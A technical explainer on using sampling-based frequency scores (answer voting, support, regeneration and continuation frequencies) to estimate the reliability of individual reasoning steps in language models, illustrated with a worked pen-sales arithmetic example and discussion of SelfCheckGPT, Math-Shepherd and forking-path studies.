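# Sampling-based frequency scores as uncertainty estimates for individual reasoning steps in language models

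## What a step-level frequency score is

When a large language model answers a question that takes several inferences, it can write them out as steps before it states a result. A step (some papers write "claim") is one statement that a reader can judge right or wrong given what precedes it. Any step may be wrong, and a step-level frequency score is a rough way of finding out which. Researchers run the model again several times and record, for each step of the original solution, the share of new runs that agree with it. They treat this share as a measure of confidence in the step, and one minus the share as its risk score.

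The method is appealing because it needs no access to the model's internals and, in most versions, no known answer. But it measures only how repeatable a step is. A mistake that the model makes nine times out of ten will score about 0.9. Agreement between samples and correctness often go together, but how closely has to be measured.

### Steps, and a running example

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got language models to write out their reasoning steps by placing a few worked solutions in the prompt (eight for most of the arithmetic tests). On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models they tried.

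Take a small problem of that kind. A shop that opens every day sells 12 pens a day at 3 dollars each, and will soon sell 2 more a day. By how much does its weekly revenue rise? The answer is 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 dollars. Suppose a model writes:

1. The shop sells 12 pens a day now.
2. It takes 36 dollars a day now.
3. It will sell 14 pens a day later.
4. It will take 44 dollars a day later.
5. Weekly revenue rises by 56 dollars.

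Step 4 has an arithmetic error, since 14 × 3 is 42. Step 5 multiplies the difference between 44 and 36 by 7, which does give 56.

A dependency graph records which steps rely on which. Its nodes are the steps, and each edge runs from a step to one that relies on it. The graph has no cycles. Here the edges are 1→2, 1→3, 3→4, 2→5 and 4→5. All the other steps are ancestors of step 5, meaning that step 5 relies on them directly or indirectly. Step 4 has one descendant, step 5. Facts stated in the question, such as the price, need no node.

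Step 5 is wrong in one sense and right in another. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, asked annotators whether a claim would be true if all its ancestors in the graph were true, and by that rule step 5 passes. Against the question itself it fails. (The example has one more wrinkle: 42 is both the correct daily revenue for step 4 and the correct weekly rise for step 5, so a program that compares bare numbers will mix them up.)

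### How a model samples text

A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each point, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so running it again produces the same text. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities.

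Temperature controls how random the draw is. In the formula that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give, each token $i$ has a raw score $u_i$, and the model divides the scores by the temperature $t$ before it turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

Sampling at temperature $t$ raises each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model has just written "14 × 3 =" and, at temperature 1, gives "42" a probability of 0.8 and "44" a probability of 0.2, the probability of the wrong answer falls to about 0.06 at temperature 0.5 and rises to a third at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Practitioners often also remove unlikely tokens before sampling, keeping either a fixed number of the most probable tokens (top-k sampling)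 or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (nucleus sampling). Holtzman and colleagues argue that the unlikely tail is unreliable because it holds tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens that together come up too often.

When the sampling temperature is near zero, every sample is the same and every step gets a frequency score of 1, whether or not it is true. At any higher temperature, the score depends partly on the temperature chosen. The same model makes the same mistake in 6% of samples at one setting and in a third of them at another.

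Two samples can also differ in far more than a single number, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. One solution to the pen problem starts with the 12 pens and works through both daily totals. Another might start with "two extra pens bring in 6 dollars a day", multiply by seven and stop. The second solution is correct even though it never mentions 14 pens or 36 dollars.

### Voting on final answers

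The use of repeated samples as a check on reasoning goes back largely to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method has three parts: prompt the model to reason step by step, sample several solutions instead of decoding one greedily, and return the most common final answer. For a question $x$ and $n$ sampled solutions with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the share of the vote that goes to an answer $a$ is

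$$\hat{p}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The bet behind it is that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, tend to end in the same place, while mistakes scatter. One of their examples concerns a 60-mile bicycle trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding gave 40 miles between the stops. One sampled solution subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, another located the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, and both reached the correct 25.

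With 40 samples per question at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, the vote was more accurate than greedy decoding for nearly every combination of model and task they tried. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the share of samples behind the winning answer closely tracked its accuracy. They suggested treating a low share as a sign that the model is unsure, and the scores described here come from that suggestion.

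The vote is now a routine baseline. *PoTRE* (2026) runs it with 8 and 16 samples at temperature 0.7. For free-form finance questions, where no two answers match word for word, it uses a language model to pick the most common answer by meaning. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses agreement across parallel samples as a confidence estimate for models that produce a reasoning trace before each answer.

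*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats the share as a Monte Carlo estimate (one made from repeated random draws) of the probability that the model gives answer $a$. Drawing more samples therefore brings the share closer to that probability, but not necessarily closer to the truth. When a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting can lower accuracy, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect for small models on most hard science problems.

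The vote also doesn't show where a solution went wrong, and this limit matters more here. Suppose seven of ten new solutions to the pen problem end in 42 and three end in 56. The original solution's answer, 56, gets a share of 0.3, which is a useful warning about the solution as a whole. But the vote uses only the last line of each sample, so it can only give each of the five steps that same 0.3, although the first three are right. *Semantic Self-Consistency* (Knappe, Li and colleagues, 2024) also criticizes standard voting for ignoring the content of the reasoning, but its method weights whole solutions by similarity and doesn't score single steps.

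The final answer also doesn't show whether the individual steps are correct. Wei and colleagues checked by hand 50 GSM8K solutions in which LaMDA 137B, another Google model, had reached the right answer, and found that two had done so by coincidence. Among 50 solutions with wrong answers, 46% consisted mostly of sound steps and were almost correct apart from something minor, such as a calculation error or one missing step. The pen solution belongs to that group. These are small samples from a single 2022 model, so the exact proportions should not carry much weight. Wang and colleagues give an example of a right answer reached from inaccurate steps. In a sampled solution to the question of whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States, the model compared two population figures, neither of them exactly correct, and rightly answered no.

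### Three frequencies with similar names

Scoring a step takes a count that concerns the step itself. Three such counts are in use, and they answer different questions.

| | What stays fixed | What the model samples | What the scorer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support frequency | The question | Complete new answers | Answers that support the step |
| Regeneration frequency | The step's aim and the premises it relies on | New attempts at that one step | Attempts with the same result |
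| Continuation frequency | The question and the solution up to and including the step | The rest of the solution | Continuations that reach a particular final answer |

Support frequency is the score most similar to the vote. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, sample five alternative answers at temperature 1.0 and have GPT-4 count how many of them contain a given claim. If one of the five puts the later daily revenue at 44 dollars, step 4 has a support frequency of 0.2 and a risk score of 0.8. The count also depends on how common a solution route is. If two of the five answers take the shortcut through the extra pens, step 3 may have a support frequency of only 0.6 even if it is correct. Rubin-Toles and colleagues call the same count "self-consistency scoring", which readers may confuse with the vote on final answers.

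Regeneration frequency generalises a procedure from *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023). *SelfCheck* has the model redo a step from its aim and the information it needs, without seeing the original step, and then compares the two results. It does this once per step, and repeating it turns the verdict into a frequency. The procedure tests only conditional correctness, since it takes the premises as true. From 14 pens at 3 dollars, most attempts should give 42, so step 4 scores close to zero. From 36 and 44 dollars, most attempts should give a weekly rise of 56, so step 5 scores close to one. Step 5's score is correct for the inference but misleading for anyone who wants to know how much more money the shop will take.

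Continuation frequency comes from work on training data. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to label individual steps without paying people to do it. In *Math-Shepherd*, they defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they had a model finish the solution eight times from that step and took the share of endings that matched the reference answer, the known correct result. In the pen problem, seven of eight continuations from step 3 might reach 42, but only one of eight from step 4 might, because it recomputes the product. That drop would suggest that the error is in step 4.

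Outside training and testing there is usually no reference answer. One can instead count the continuations that reach the solution's own answer, which is 56 here, but step 4 then scores high because the later steps carry its error forward. Even with a reference answer, the count measures how useful a step is for reaching that answer, and a continuation can reach it through bad reasoning. Peiyi Wang and colleagues accept this as noise in their labels.

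The counts measure different things, so a disagreement between them can be informative. Step 5 would probably have low support, because few fresh answers end in 56, but a high regeneration frequency. That pattern suggests an error carried over from an earlier step. Step 4 would score low on both, as expected for the step where the error first occurs.

### Discrimination and calibration

A score can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct steps above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Calibration is how closely the scores match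 the observed rate of correctness. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the steps scored 0.8 are correct.

If six of ten steps are right and four are wrong, there are 24 ways to pair a right step with a wrong one. Suppose one score gives every right step 1.0 and every wrong step 0.8. The right step scores higher in all 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 1, but the score is very poorly calibrated because none of the steps scored 0.8 is right. A second score that gives all ten steps 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of them are right. However, all 24 pairs are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score cannot be used to identify any of the errors.

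Discussions of these scores sometimes confuse calibration with discrimination. Wang and colleagues found that PaLM-540B assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions, and they write that the model is "not well calibrated and thus cannot distinguish well" between correct and wrong ones. But poor calibration doesn't always imply poor discrimination, as the first score above shows. Miao and colleagues give a clear real example of missing discrimination in *SelfCheck*, citing earlier tests in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a whole solution was correct. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it accepted every correct solution and every incorrect one. On GSM8K it accepted 98% of each.

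For removing wrong steps, discrimination matters most. Anyone with labelled examples can fix the first score by setting a cutoff at 0.9, but no cutoff helps the second. Conformal prediction is a way to choose such a cutoff so that the error rate on similar new examples stays below a set level. Calibration matters when somebody wants to read 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right. That reading is unreliable for frequency scores, because the slip in step 4 would score 0.06, 0.2 or 0.33 depending only on the sampling temperature.

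## Counting how many fresh answers support a step

Mohri and Hashimoto designed their count of supporting answers for text in general, including biographies and answers to search queries. Rubin-Toles and colleagues applied it to mathematical reasoning and kept the wording of the prompt that compares steps with answers. In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested their method against the filter that Mohri and Hashimoto built on these scores.

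### From a solution to a set of marks

The prompt first has GPT-4 split the solution into "small, independent claims". In the same call, GPT-4 rates its confidence in each claim, from 1 for obvious facts such as 1 + 1 = 2 down to 0 for obscure ones such as a little-known person's birthday. Claims in a biography fit the word "independent" better than steps in mathematics, most of which use the results of earlier steps. How GPT-4 splits the solution also affects the scores. If it merged steps 2 and 4 of the pen problem into one claim ("the shop takes 36 dollars a day now and will take 44 later"), only an answer that agreed with both halves would support it, so the wrong half would lower the score of the right one.

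Next, the model writes the five fresh answers without seeing the first solution, so each can take its own route.

GPT-4 then receives the list of claims and one fresh answer. It marks each claim 1 if the answer supports it, −1 if the answer contradicts it, and 0 if the two are unrelated. It returns only the marks, and repeats this for each of the five answers. The marking prompt contains neither the question nor a reference answer, so a mark shows only whether two texts by the same model agree.

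For the pen problem, suppose the five fresh answers look like this:

- Answers A and B work out both daily totals correctly, 36 and 42 dollars, and end with a weekly rise of 42.
- Answer C takes the same route but repeats the slip. It puts the later daily total at 44 dollars and ends with 56.
- Answers D and E take the shortcut of 2 extra pens × 3 dollars × 7 days and end with 42. Both mention the 12 pens that the shop sells now, and D adds that sales will rise to 14.

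If GPT-4 also makes no marking errors and looks only for what an answer states, the five steps collect 5, 3, 4, 1 and 1 marks of support, for support frequencies of 1.0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. A marking model that did its own arithmetic could also find support for 36 dollars in D and E, since both give the 12 pens and the price.

Step 2 is correct and none of the five answers contradicts it, but it scores only 0.6 because D and E don't include the 36 dollar figure. For step 5, the count is the number of answers that end in 56, so support frequency on the last step equals the share of votes for that final answer.

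The marks also leave out some of the evidence in the shortcut answers. D and E put the daily rise at 6 dollars, while steps 2 and 4 together imply a rise of 8, so if D and E are right, at least one of the two steps is wrong. But GPT-4 marks the claims one at a time, and neither step alone conflicts with a rise of 6 dollars.

### Adding up the marks

Mohri and Hashimoto describe the score as a count of appearances, as do Rubin-Toles and colleagues. Neither group explains how a mark of −1 affects the score. It could count as zero, like an omission, or cancel a mark of support.

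Let $s$, $d$ and $o$ be the shares of fresh answers that support a step, contradict it and omit it, so that $s + d + o = 1$. The plain count is $s$. Subtracting contradictions gives $s - d$. Leaving out the answers that omit the step gives $s/(s+d)$, the share of support among the rest.

| Step | Correct? | Support | Contradict | Omit | $s$ | $s-d$ | $s/(s+d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sells 12 pens a day now | Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
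| 2. Takes 36 dollars a day now | Yes | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3. Will sell 14 pens a day | Yes | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4. Will take 44 dollars a day | No | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.33 |
| 5. Weekly rise of 56 dollars | No | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

All three rules rank the correct steps above the wrong ones here. But with the plain count, a cutoff of 0.7 would remove step 2, which is correct, along with the two wrong steps.

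It is easier to see what subtraction does after rescaling $s - d$ to run from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{(s-d)+1}{2} = s + \frac{o}{2}$$

Subtracting contradictions is thus the same as giving every omission half a vote. This raises step 2 from 0.6 to 0.8 and step 4 from 0.2 to 0.4. Rubin-Toles and colleagues define their scores as lying between 0 and 1, but a plain count and a rescaled difference both fit that range, so we can't tell from the range which rule they used.

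If every fresh answer either supports or contradicts each step, then $s - d = 2s - 1$, and the two rules rank the steps in the same order. The choice between them therefore matters only when answers skip steps, which is common in reasoning. Suppose one of five fresh answers contains a correct side calculation and the other four skip it, while two of the five contain a common error and the other three contradict it. The plain count gives the correct step 0.2 and the error 0.4, so it ranks the error higher. Subtraction gives them 0.2 and −0.2, which ranks the correct step higher.

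A drawback of subtraction is that it can score a later step lower than the one containing the error. Every fresh answer gives a final figure, whatever method it uses, so any of them can contradict a wrong final answer, while only those that compute the same intermediate quantity can contradict a wrong intermediate result. In the table, step 5 therefore falls to −0.6 and step 4 only to −0.2, although the error occurs in step 4. A user who starts checking at the lowest score would begin one step too late.

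Leaving out omissions separates the correct pen steps from the rest most clearly, since all three get 1.0. But the scores then rest on fewer answers, only three for step 4. A step with one supporting answer and four omissions gets the same 1.0 as a step that all five answers support, and a step that no fresh answer addresses gets no score. It may be better to keep the support and contradiction counts separate. The marking prompt already collects both.

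The plain count also produces many ties. With five answers, the count can take only six values, so any solution with more than six steps must contain a tie. Mohri and Hashimoto break ties with the confidence ratings that GPT-4 gave when it split the text, so their results for frequency scoring reflect a mixture of agreement and self-rating.

The results for mathematics are encouraging. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's claims by hand on the first 50 problems they took from MATH. Before filtering, about 75% of the solutions contained no wrong claim. Filtering out low-scoring claims raised that share by about 15 points and removed roughly 10% of the claims. For biographies, the filter had to remove about half of the claims to raise the share from around 25% to around 80%. These figures are rough because each dataset had only 50 inputs.

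In one of their examples, the filter works as intended on a chain of steps. The problem was to compute $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. GPT-4 gave all three terms as $i$ and the sum as $3i$, but the middle term is $-i$. The filter kept the two correct powers and removed the wrong one and the total, which left the reader one power to work out.

### SelfCheckGPT, an earlier version for biographies

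A year earlier, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) compared parts of a text with fresh samples in *SelfCheckGPT* to detect hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up, without access to the model's probabilities or an outside database. They reasoned that a model which has learned about a person will give much the same facts every time, while invented facts will vary between samples.

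Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, nearly all of them people. For each subject, it wrote a main passage at temperature 0 and 20 more passages at temperature 1.0. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences of the main passages and found that 27.0% were accurate, 33.1% had minor inaccuracies and 39.9% had major ones. The researchers then scored every sentence against the 20 samples using five methods, including some based on word counts or similarity and one that asked a language model whether a sample supported the sentence.

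SelfCheckGPT scored sentences from biographies, not reasoning steps, so its experiment didn't test whether the idea works for a chain of inferences. The paper also notes that one sentence can mix true and false information. Splitting the text into smaller claims, as Mohri and Hashimoto do, reduces that problem.

The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of the flagged sentences are inaccurate as the method flags more of them. Random scoring got 72.96 out of 100, because about 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. The best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities got 87.51, and the two best sampling methods got 92.50 and 93.42. A harder test left out the passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely and looked only for major inaccuracies in the rest. Random scoring got 29.72 on this test, and the same two sampling methods got 45.17 and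 53.19. Sampling still did better than random scoring, but the scores above 90 were in large part due to how much GPT-3 made up.

These two methods differ in how they treat omissions. The one that scored 92.50 uses natural language inference, in which a classifier judges whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Manakul and colleagues discard the neutral option and turn the classifier's raw scores for entailment, $z_e$, and contradiction, $z_c$, into a probability of contradiction:

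$$P(\text{contradict}) = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\exp(z_e) + \exp(z_c)}$$

The sentence's risk score is the average of this value over the 20 samples. A sample that omits the fact still counts toward the average. If the classifier favors neither label, the sample's value is 0.5, or half a vote, as with subtraction.

The method that scored 93.42 prompts ChatGPT with "Is the sentence supported by the context above?", using one sample as the context. A "no" adds 1 to the risk and a "yes" adds 0. The answer should be "no" whether the sample contradicts the sentence or leaves the fact out, so this method treats the two cases alike, while the classifier method partly distinguishes them.

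The method that penalises omissions did slightly better, and clearly better on the harder test, but this doesn't establish that omissions are informative in biographies, though they may be. One method used a small classifier and the other used ChatGPT, so the gap could come from differences in how accurately the two models interpret text. A cruder method, which scores a sentence by its rarest word across the samples, reached 85.63 on the main test. That result doesn't show whether omissions are informative either, because a birth year can be rare if the other samples leave it out or if they give a different one.

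### Why an omission means less in reasoning

A fresh answer supports a step only if it addresses the same point and then agrees. If a share $r$ of answers address the point and a share $q$ of those agree, the expected support frequency is

$$s = r \times q$$

Steps 2 and 4 of the pen problem both have $r = 0.6$, because three of the five answers work out daily totals. But $q$ is 1 for step 2 and 1/3 for step 4. Most of the information about errors is in $q$, while $r$ mainly reflects how popular the route is. A low support frequency can come from a low $q$ or a low $r$.

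An omission is evidence against a step only if fresh answers omit wrong steps more often than right ones. D and E leave out the later daily total because the shortcut doesn't need it. The model wrote them without seeing the original solution, so they would have left the total out even if that solution had correctly put it at 42 dollars. Their omission therefore doesn't indicate whether step 4 is right. The evidence against step 4 comes from A and B, which compute the same quantity and get a different result.

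Answers that take the same route can also differ in which steps they write out, such as a small addition. Rubin-Toles and colleagues print several solutions in which a filter that used only scores removed a correct intermediate step, while their own method, which also uses the dependency graph, kept it. In one problem, a man has two 2-hour physical therapy sessions a week for 6 weeks, at 125 dollars an hour. The score-only filter kept the 12 sessions and the total of 3,000 dollars but removed the step that calculates 250 dollars per session. In another, about a bus with men and women in the ratio 5:9, it removed 5 + 9 = 14 but kept the next step, which divides by 14.

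If the fresh answers left these steps out, that would explain both cases. Someone who counts 24 hours of therapy and multiplies by 125 gets 3,000 without calculating 250, and many people would add 5 and 9 in their heads. But Rubin-Toles and colleagues don't give the scores of these steps, so this explanation is a guess.

Recalled facts are different because they rarely replace one another. A biography that states where a person was born still needs to state their profession. If a model has learned that someone was an architect, nearly every fresh biography should mention it, and a profession that appears in only one of five is suspicious. A low count is less suspicious for less prominent facts, since a biography may leave out one real prize among many. Rubin-Toles and colleagues accept that judging claims separately may be appropriate for pure recall, such as writing biographies, but reject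 it for reasoning. When they tried to generate dependency graphs for biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, which they attribute to the facts having no inherent order.

Scores for reasoning steps should still take some account of omissions. Suppose the pen solution contained an extra step: "The shop pays 5 dollars a week for a larger display." The question mentions no display, so none of the five fresh answers would support or contradict this step. The plain count gives it 0, correctly marking it as suspect. Subtraction gives it 0.5 after rescaling, and the rule that leaves out omissions gives it no score.

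Now suppose the extra step were "The shop takes 252 dollars a week now." This is correct, since 36 × 7 is 252, but none of the five answers calculates it. It gets five marks of 0, the same as the invented display, so no rule for adding up the marks can separate the two. To separate them, the model would have to try the step again, starting from the 36 dollars a day already calculated in the solution.

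## Sampling again from a step within the solution

Redoing a step from its premises can help distinguish the correct weekly total of 252 dollars from the invented display fee. A model given 36 dollars a day and asked for a weekly figure should return 252 in most attempts. Its answers should vary if it is asked for the weekly cost of a display that isn't in the question, because it has nothing to calculate that cost from.

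When sampling starts from inside a solution, the model's input includes part of the text being tested, so an error in that part can affect every sample. This is less of a problem for regeneration, which gives the model only a step's premises, than for continuation, which also gives it the step itself.

### Redoing a single step

Miao and colleagues split the check into separate calls to the model, because asking it outright whether a step was correct worked poorly. In *SelfCheck*, each step goes through four stages:

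1. The model reads the question and the solution up to and including the step, and describes in one sentence what the step does.
2. It lists the earlier steps and the sentences of the question that the step directly follows from.
3. In a new call that contains only the description and those premises, it tries to do the step itself.
4. It compares the new attempt with the original and states whether the attempt supports the original conclusion, contradicts it or is not directly related to it.

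The description from stage 1 must not reveal the result. If it read "works out that the shop will take 44 dollars a day", the prompt in stage 3 would contain the number being tested. Miao and colleagues therefore ask for a brief sentence that doesn't copy the steps.

One of their examples asks for the area inside a curve. The original solution correctly reached the equation $6x = x^2 + y^2$, but then completed the square incorrectly and got a circle of radius 3/2. The new attempt, working from the equation alone, got a circle of radius 3, and the comparison flagged the step. The original solution then computed an area of $9\pi/4$, which is correct for a circle of radius 3/2. Regeneration should pass that later step, just as it should pass step 5 of the pen problem.

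*SelfCheck* then turns the verdicts into one weight for the whole solution. If $c$ steps got the verdict "contradicts" and $u$ steps got "not directly related", the weight is

$$w = 2\,\sigma(-c - 0.3u), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A solution whose steps are all supported gets a weight of 1. One contradiction lowers the weight to 0.54, and two lower it to 0.24. Supported steps don't raise the weight, because otherwise a solution could gain weight just by being long. A longer solution can still lose weight, because each extra step may get an inconclusive verdict. Four inconclusive verdicts lower the weight to 0.46, which is less than the 0.54 for one contradiction. A verdict can be inconclusive when a step has several valid results, such as when it simplifies an equation.

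The weights then replace equal votes when the model picks among several solutions to the same question. The tests with two solutions per question are the easiest to interpret. If exactly one of the two is right, an ordinary vote is tied and picks the right one half the time. If both are right or both are wrong, the weights make no difference. So the published accuracies imply how often the weights favored the right solution when the two disagreed in this way:

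| Model that solved / model that checked | GSM8K | MathQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 / GPT-3.5 | 61% | 70% | 59% |
| GPT-4 / GPT-4 | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4 / GPT-3.5 | 62% | 76% | 55% |

MathQA is a set of multiple-choice maths problems. The percentages work like an AUROC for pairs of solutions to the same question, so 50% is chance. Most are slightly above chance.

Miao and colleagues hoped that a new attempt would not repeat the original error, and they suggest that using a different model as the checker helps prevent this. On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 48% at checking its own solutions, no better than chance, while the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 62%. But GPT-4 solved GSM8K questions correctly so often that only about 41 of the 500 had one right and one wrong solution, so the difference between the two scores amounts to six questions.

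They also tested which parts of the procedure matter, using 100 MathQA questions. They averaged the success rates on right and wrong solutions, so 50% is again chance. *SelfCheck* scored 66.7%, compared with 57.2% when the model judged each step in a single prompt and 63.1% when it kept the first two stages but then looked for errors instead of redoing the step. More of the gain thus came from isolating the step and its premises than from redoing the step. These results are for whole solutions, so they don't measure how often the verdict on an individual step was correct.

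A regeneration frequency can come from repeating all four stages of the check or only stages 3 and 4. Repeating only stages 3 and 4 takes less compute, but if stage 2 left out a premise, such as the price of a pen, every attempt will lack it, and a correct step may score close to zero. Repeating all four stages avoids relying on one list of premises.

### Continuing towards a known answer

Peiyi Wang and colleagues turned their continuation counts into step labels in two ways. Suppose $N$ continuations from step $s_i$ end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and $a^*$ is the reference answer. The soft label is the share that end correctly:

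$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The hard label asks only whether any of them did:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the pen problem, the soft labels of steps 3 and 4 are 7/8 and 1/8. Both hard labels are 1, so they don't show the error.

The hard label becomes more lenient as $N$ grows. If a continuation from a wrong step has probability $p$ of reaching the right answer anyway, the hard label will call the step good with probability

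$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

For $p = 1/8$, this is 41% with four continuations, 66% with eight and 99% with 32. Peiyi Wang and colleagues found that hard labels became less accurate beyond four continuations, which they attributed to false positives. They still trained on hard labels with eight continuations because this fitted a standard training pipeline, and they report that soft labels produced a verifier of about the same quality.

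That verifier learns to predict the labels, so it can score steps without a reference answer. When choosing among 256 candidate solutions from a fine-tuned LLaMA2-70B, it picked a right answer for 93.2% of GSM8K questions and 44.5% of a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 88.0% and 39.4% for voting. The labels must therefore contain useful information, even if many are wrong. But this test also counts only final answers, so it doesn't show that the verifier gives low scores specifically to the wrong steps.

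A correct step can also have a low soft label. The first step of a hard problem, for example, may lead to the right answer in only one of eight continuations because the rest of the problem is hard. The change in the label from one step to the next is more informative than its level, but both depend on which model writes the continuations. Peiyi Wang and colleagues used one 7B model to write them, regardless of which model had written the solution. In a separate test, label quality fell markedly when they removed the test questions from the continuing model's training data. A low soft label on an unfamiliar problem may therefore reflect the continuing model's weakness more than a fault in the step.

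### Continuing without a known answer

Without a reference answer, one can still look at how the final answers are distributed. Let $p_k(a)$ be the share of continuations from step $k$ that end in answer $a$. The simplest measure of concentration is the largest of these shares. To measure how far step $k$ moved the distribution, one can use the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

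$$\text{TV}(p_{k-1}, p_k) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p_{k-1}(a) - p_k(a)|$$

Suppose we sample five continuations from each step of the pen solution. From step 3, four end in 42 dollars and one in 56. From step 4, one ends in 42 and four in 56. The concentration is 0.8 both times, so it doesn't reveal the error. The distance between the two distributions is 0.6, which shows that step 4 changed the likely answer but not whether it improved it.

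In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tracked such changes token by token in GPT-3.5. They started from a single answer by the model, the base path. At each position, they replaced the original token with each alternative that the model was reasonably likely to have written, and sampled a batch of continuations. They used a second language model call to extract the final answers, then averaged these, weighted by the token probabilities, to get one distribution per position. Finally, they used change point detection, a statistical method, to find the positions where the distribution jumped.

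"Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation" calls a token that causes a large change a forking token, and reports many of them across seven tasks. Some were content words, such as the year after "the current year is". Others were punctuation marks or function words, such as "that" where "who" was also possible.

One of their examples shows why concentration is a risky measure of confidence. For a question from the HotpotQA benchmark, the most common final answer was at first Robin Tunney, which is correct. At token 34, the samples began to agree strongly on Mia Sara, which is wrong. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues interpret certainty as the model's degree of belief and contrast that with calibration.

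Small changes in these distributions may be noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations for each likely token at each position. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8B models, sampling at every token for one model and at every sentence for the other. For two questions, they used up to 1,000 continuations. With 20 continuations, it was hard to tell real forks from noise by eye. With hundreds, a few sharp changes remained, but most of each curve became flat or drifted slowly, which suggests that the jitter between forking points comes mostly from small samples.

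*Forking Fast* also describes an estimate that needs fewer samples because it pools the counts from neighboring positions between detected jumps. With five continuations at every fourth token, pooling improved the estimate as much as taking five times as many samples. With 100 continuations, pooling did not help, and at the largest forks it did slightly worse than the raw counts. This limits its use for finding errors, since a wrong step that changes the answer may cause such a fork.

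The same paper cites *Thought Anchors*, by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), and *Thought Branches*, by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), among work showing that some steps strongly affect what a model does while many others matter little. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, reach a similar view without sampling continuations. They found that confidence measures predicted correctness up to 6 percentage points better when based on only a few pivotal positions than when averaged over the whole text.

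Their main experiment also helps interpret concentration early in a solution. They trained probes, small networks that predict the final answer from a model's internal activations while it reasons. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit, then exceeded 90%. Yet a model that counts reliably would reach the same answer in nearly every continuation, even from its first step, because its procedure is dependable and not because it has already worked out the answer.

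### Adding a step and replacing it

The distance between $p_{k-1}$ and $p_k$ measures the effect of adding step $k$. It can be close to zero even if that step decides the final answer, because $p_{k-1}$ is already an average over all the steps the model might write next.

Suppose the model makes the slip to 44 dollars nine times out of ten. Let $p'$ be the distribution of final answers when it writes something else. Then

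$$p_3 = 0.9\,p_4 + 0.1\,p' \quad\text{and so}\quad \text{TV}(p_3, p_4) = 0.1 \times \text{TV}(p', p_4) \le 0.1$$

The distribution hardly changes at step 4, because most continuations from step 3 already contained the same error. An error that the model repeats in most or all of its samples therefore causes almost no shift when it appears.

Replacing the step shows how much it influences the answer. If we change 44 to 42 and sample from there, nearly all continuations should end in 42 dollars instead of 56. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues also make this kind of comparison. They look for jumps along the base path and check whether an alternative token would have led to a very different distribution, since a path the model didn't take may not show up as a jump.

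*Forking Fast* can miss the right replacement because it tries only tokens to which the model gives a probability of at least 5%. If the correct number is less likely than that, the analysis never samples from it, and the wrong step looks as if it had no serious alternative. Regenerating from the premises has the same problem, since it will also produce the wrong number nearly every time.

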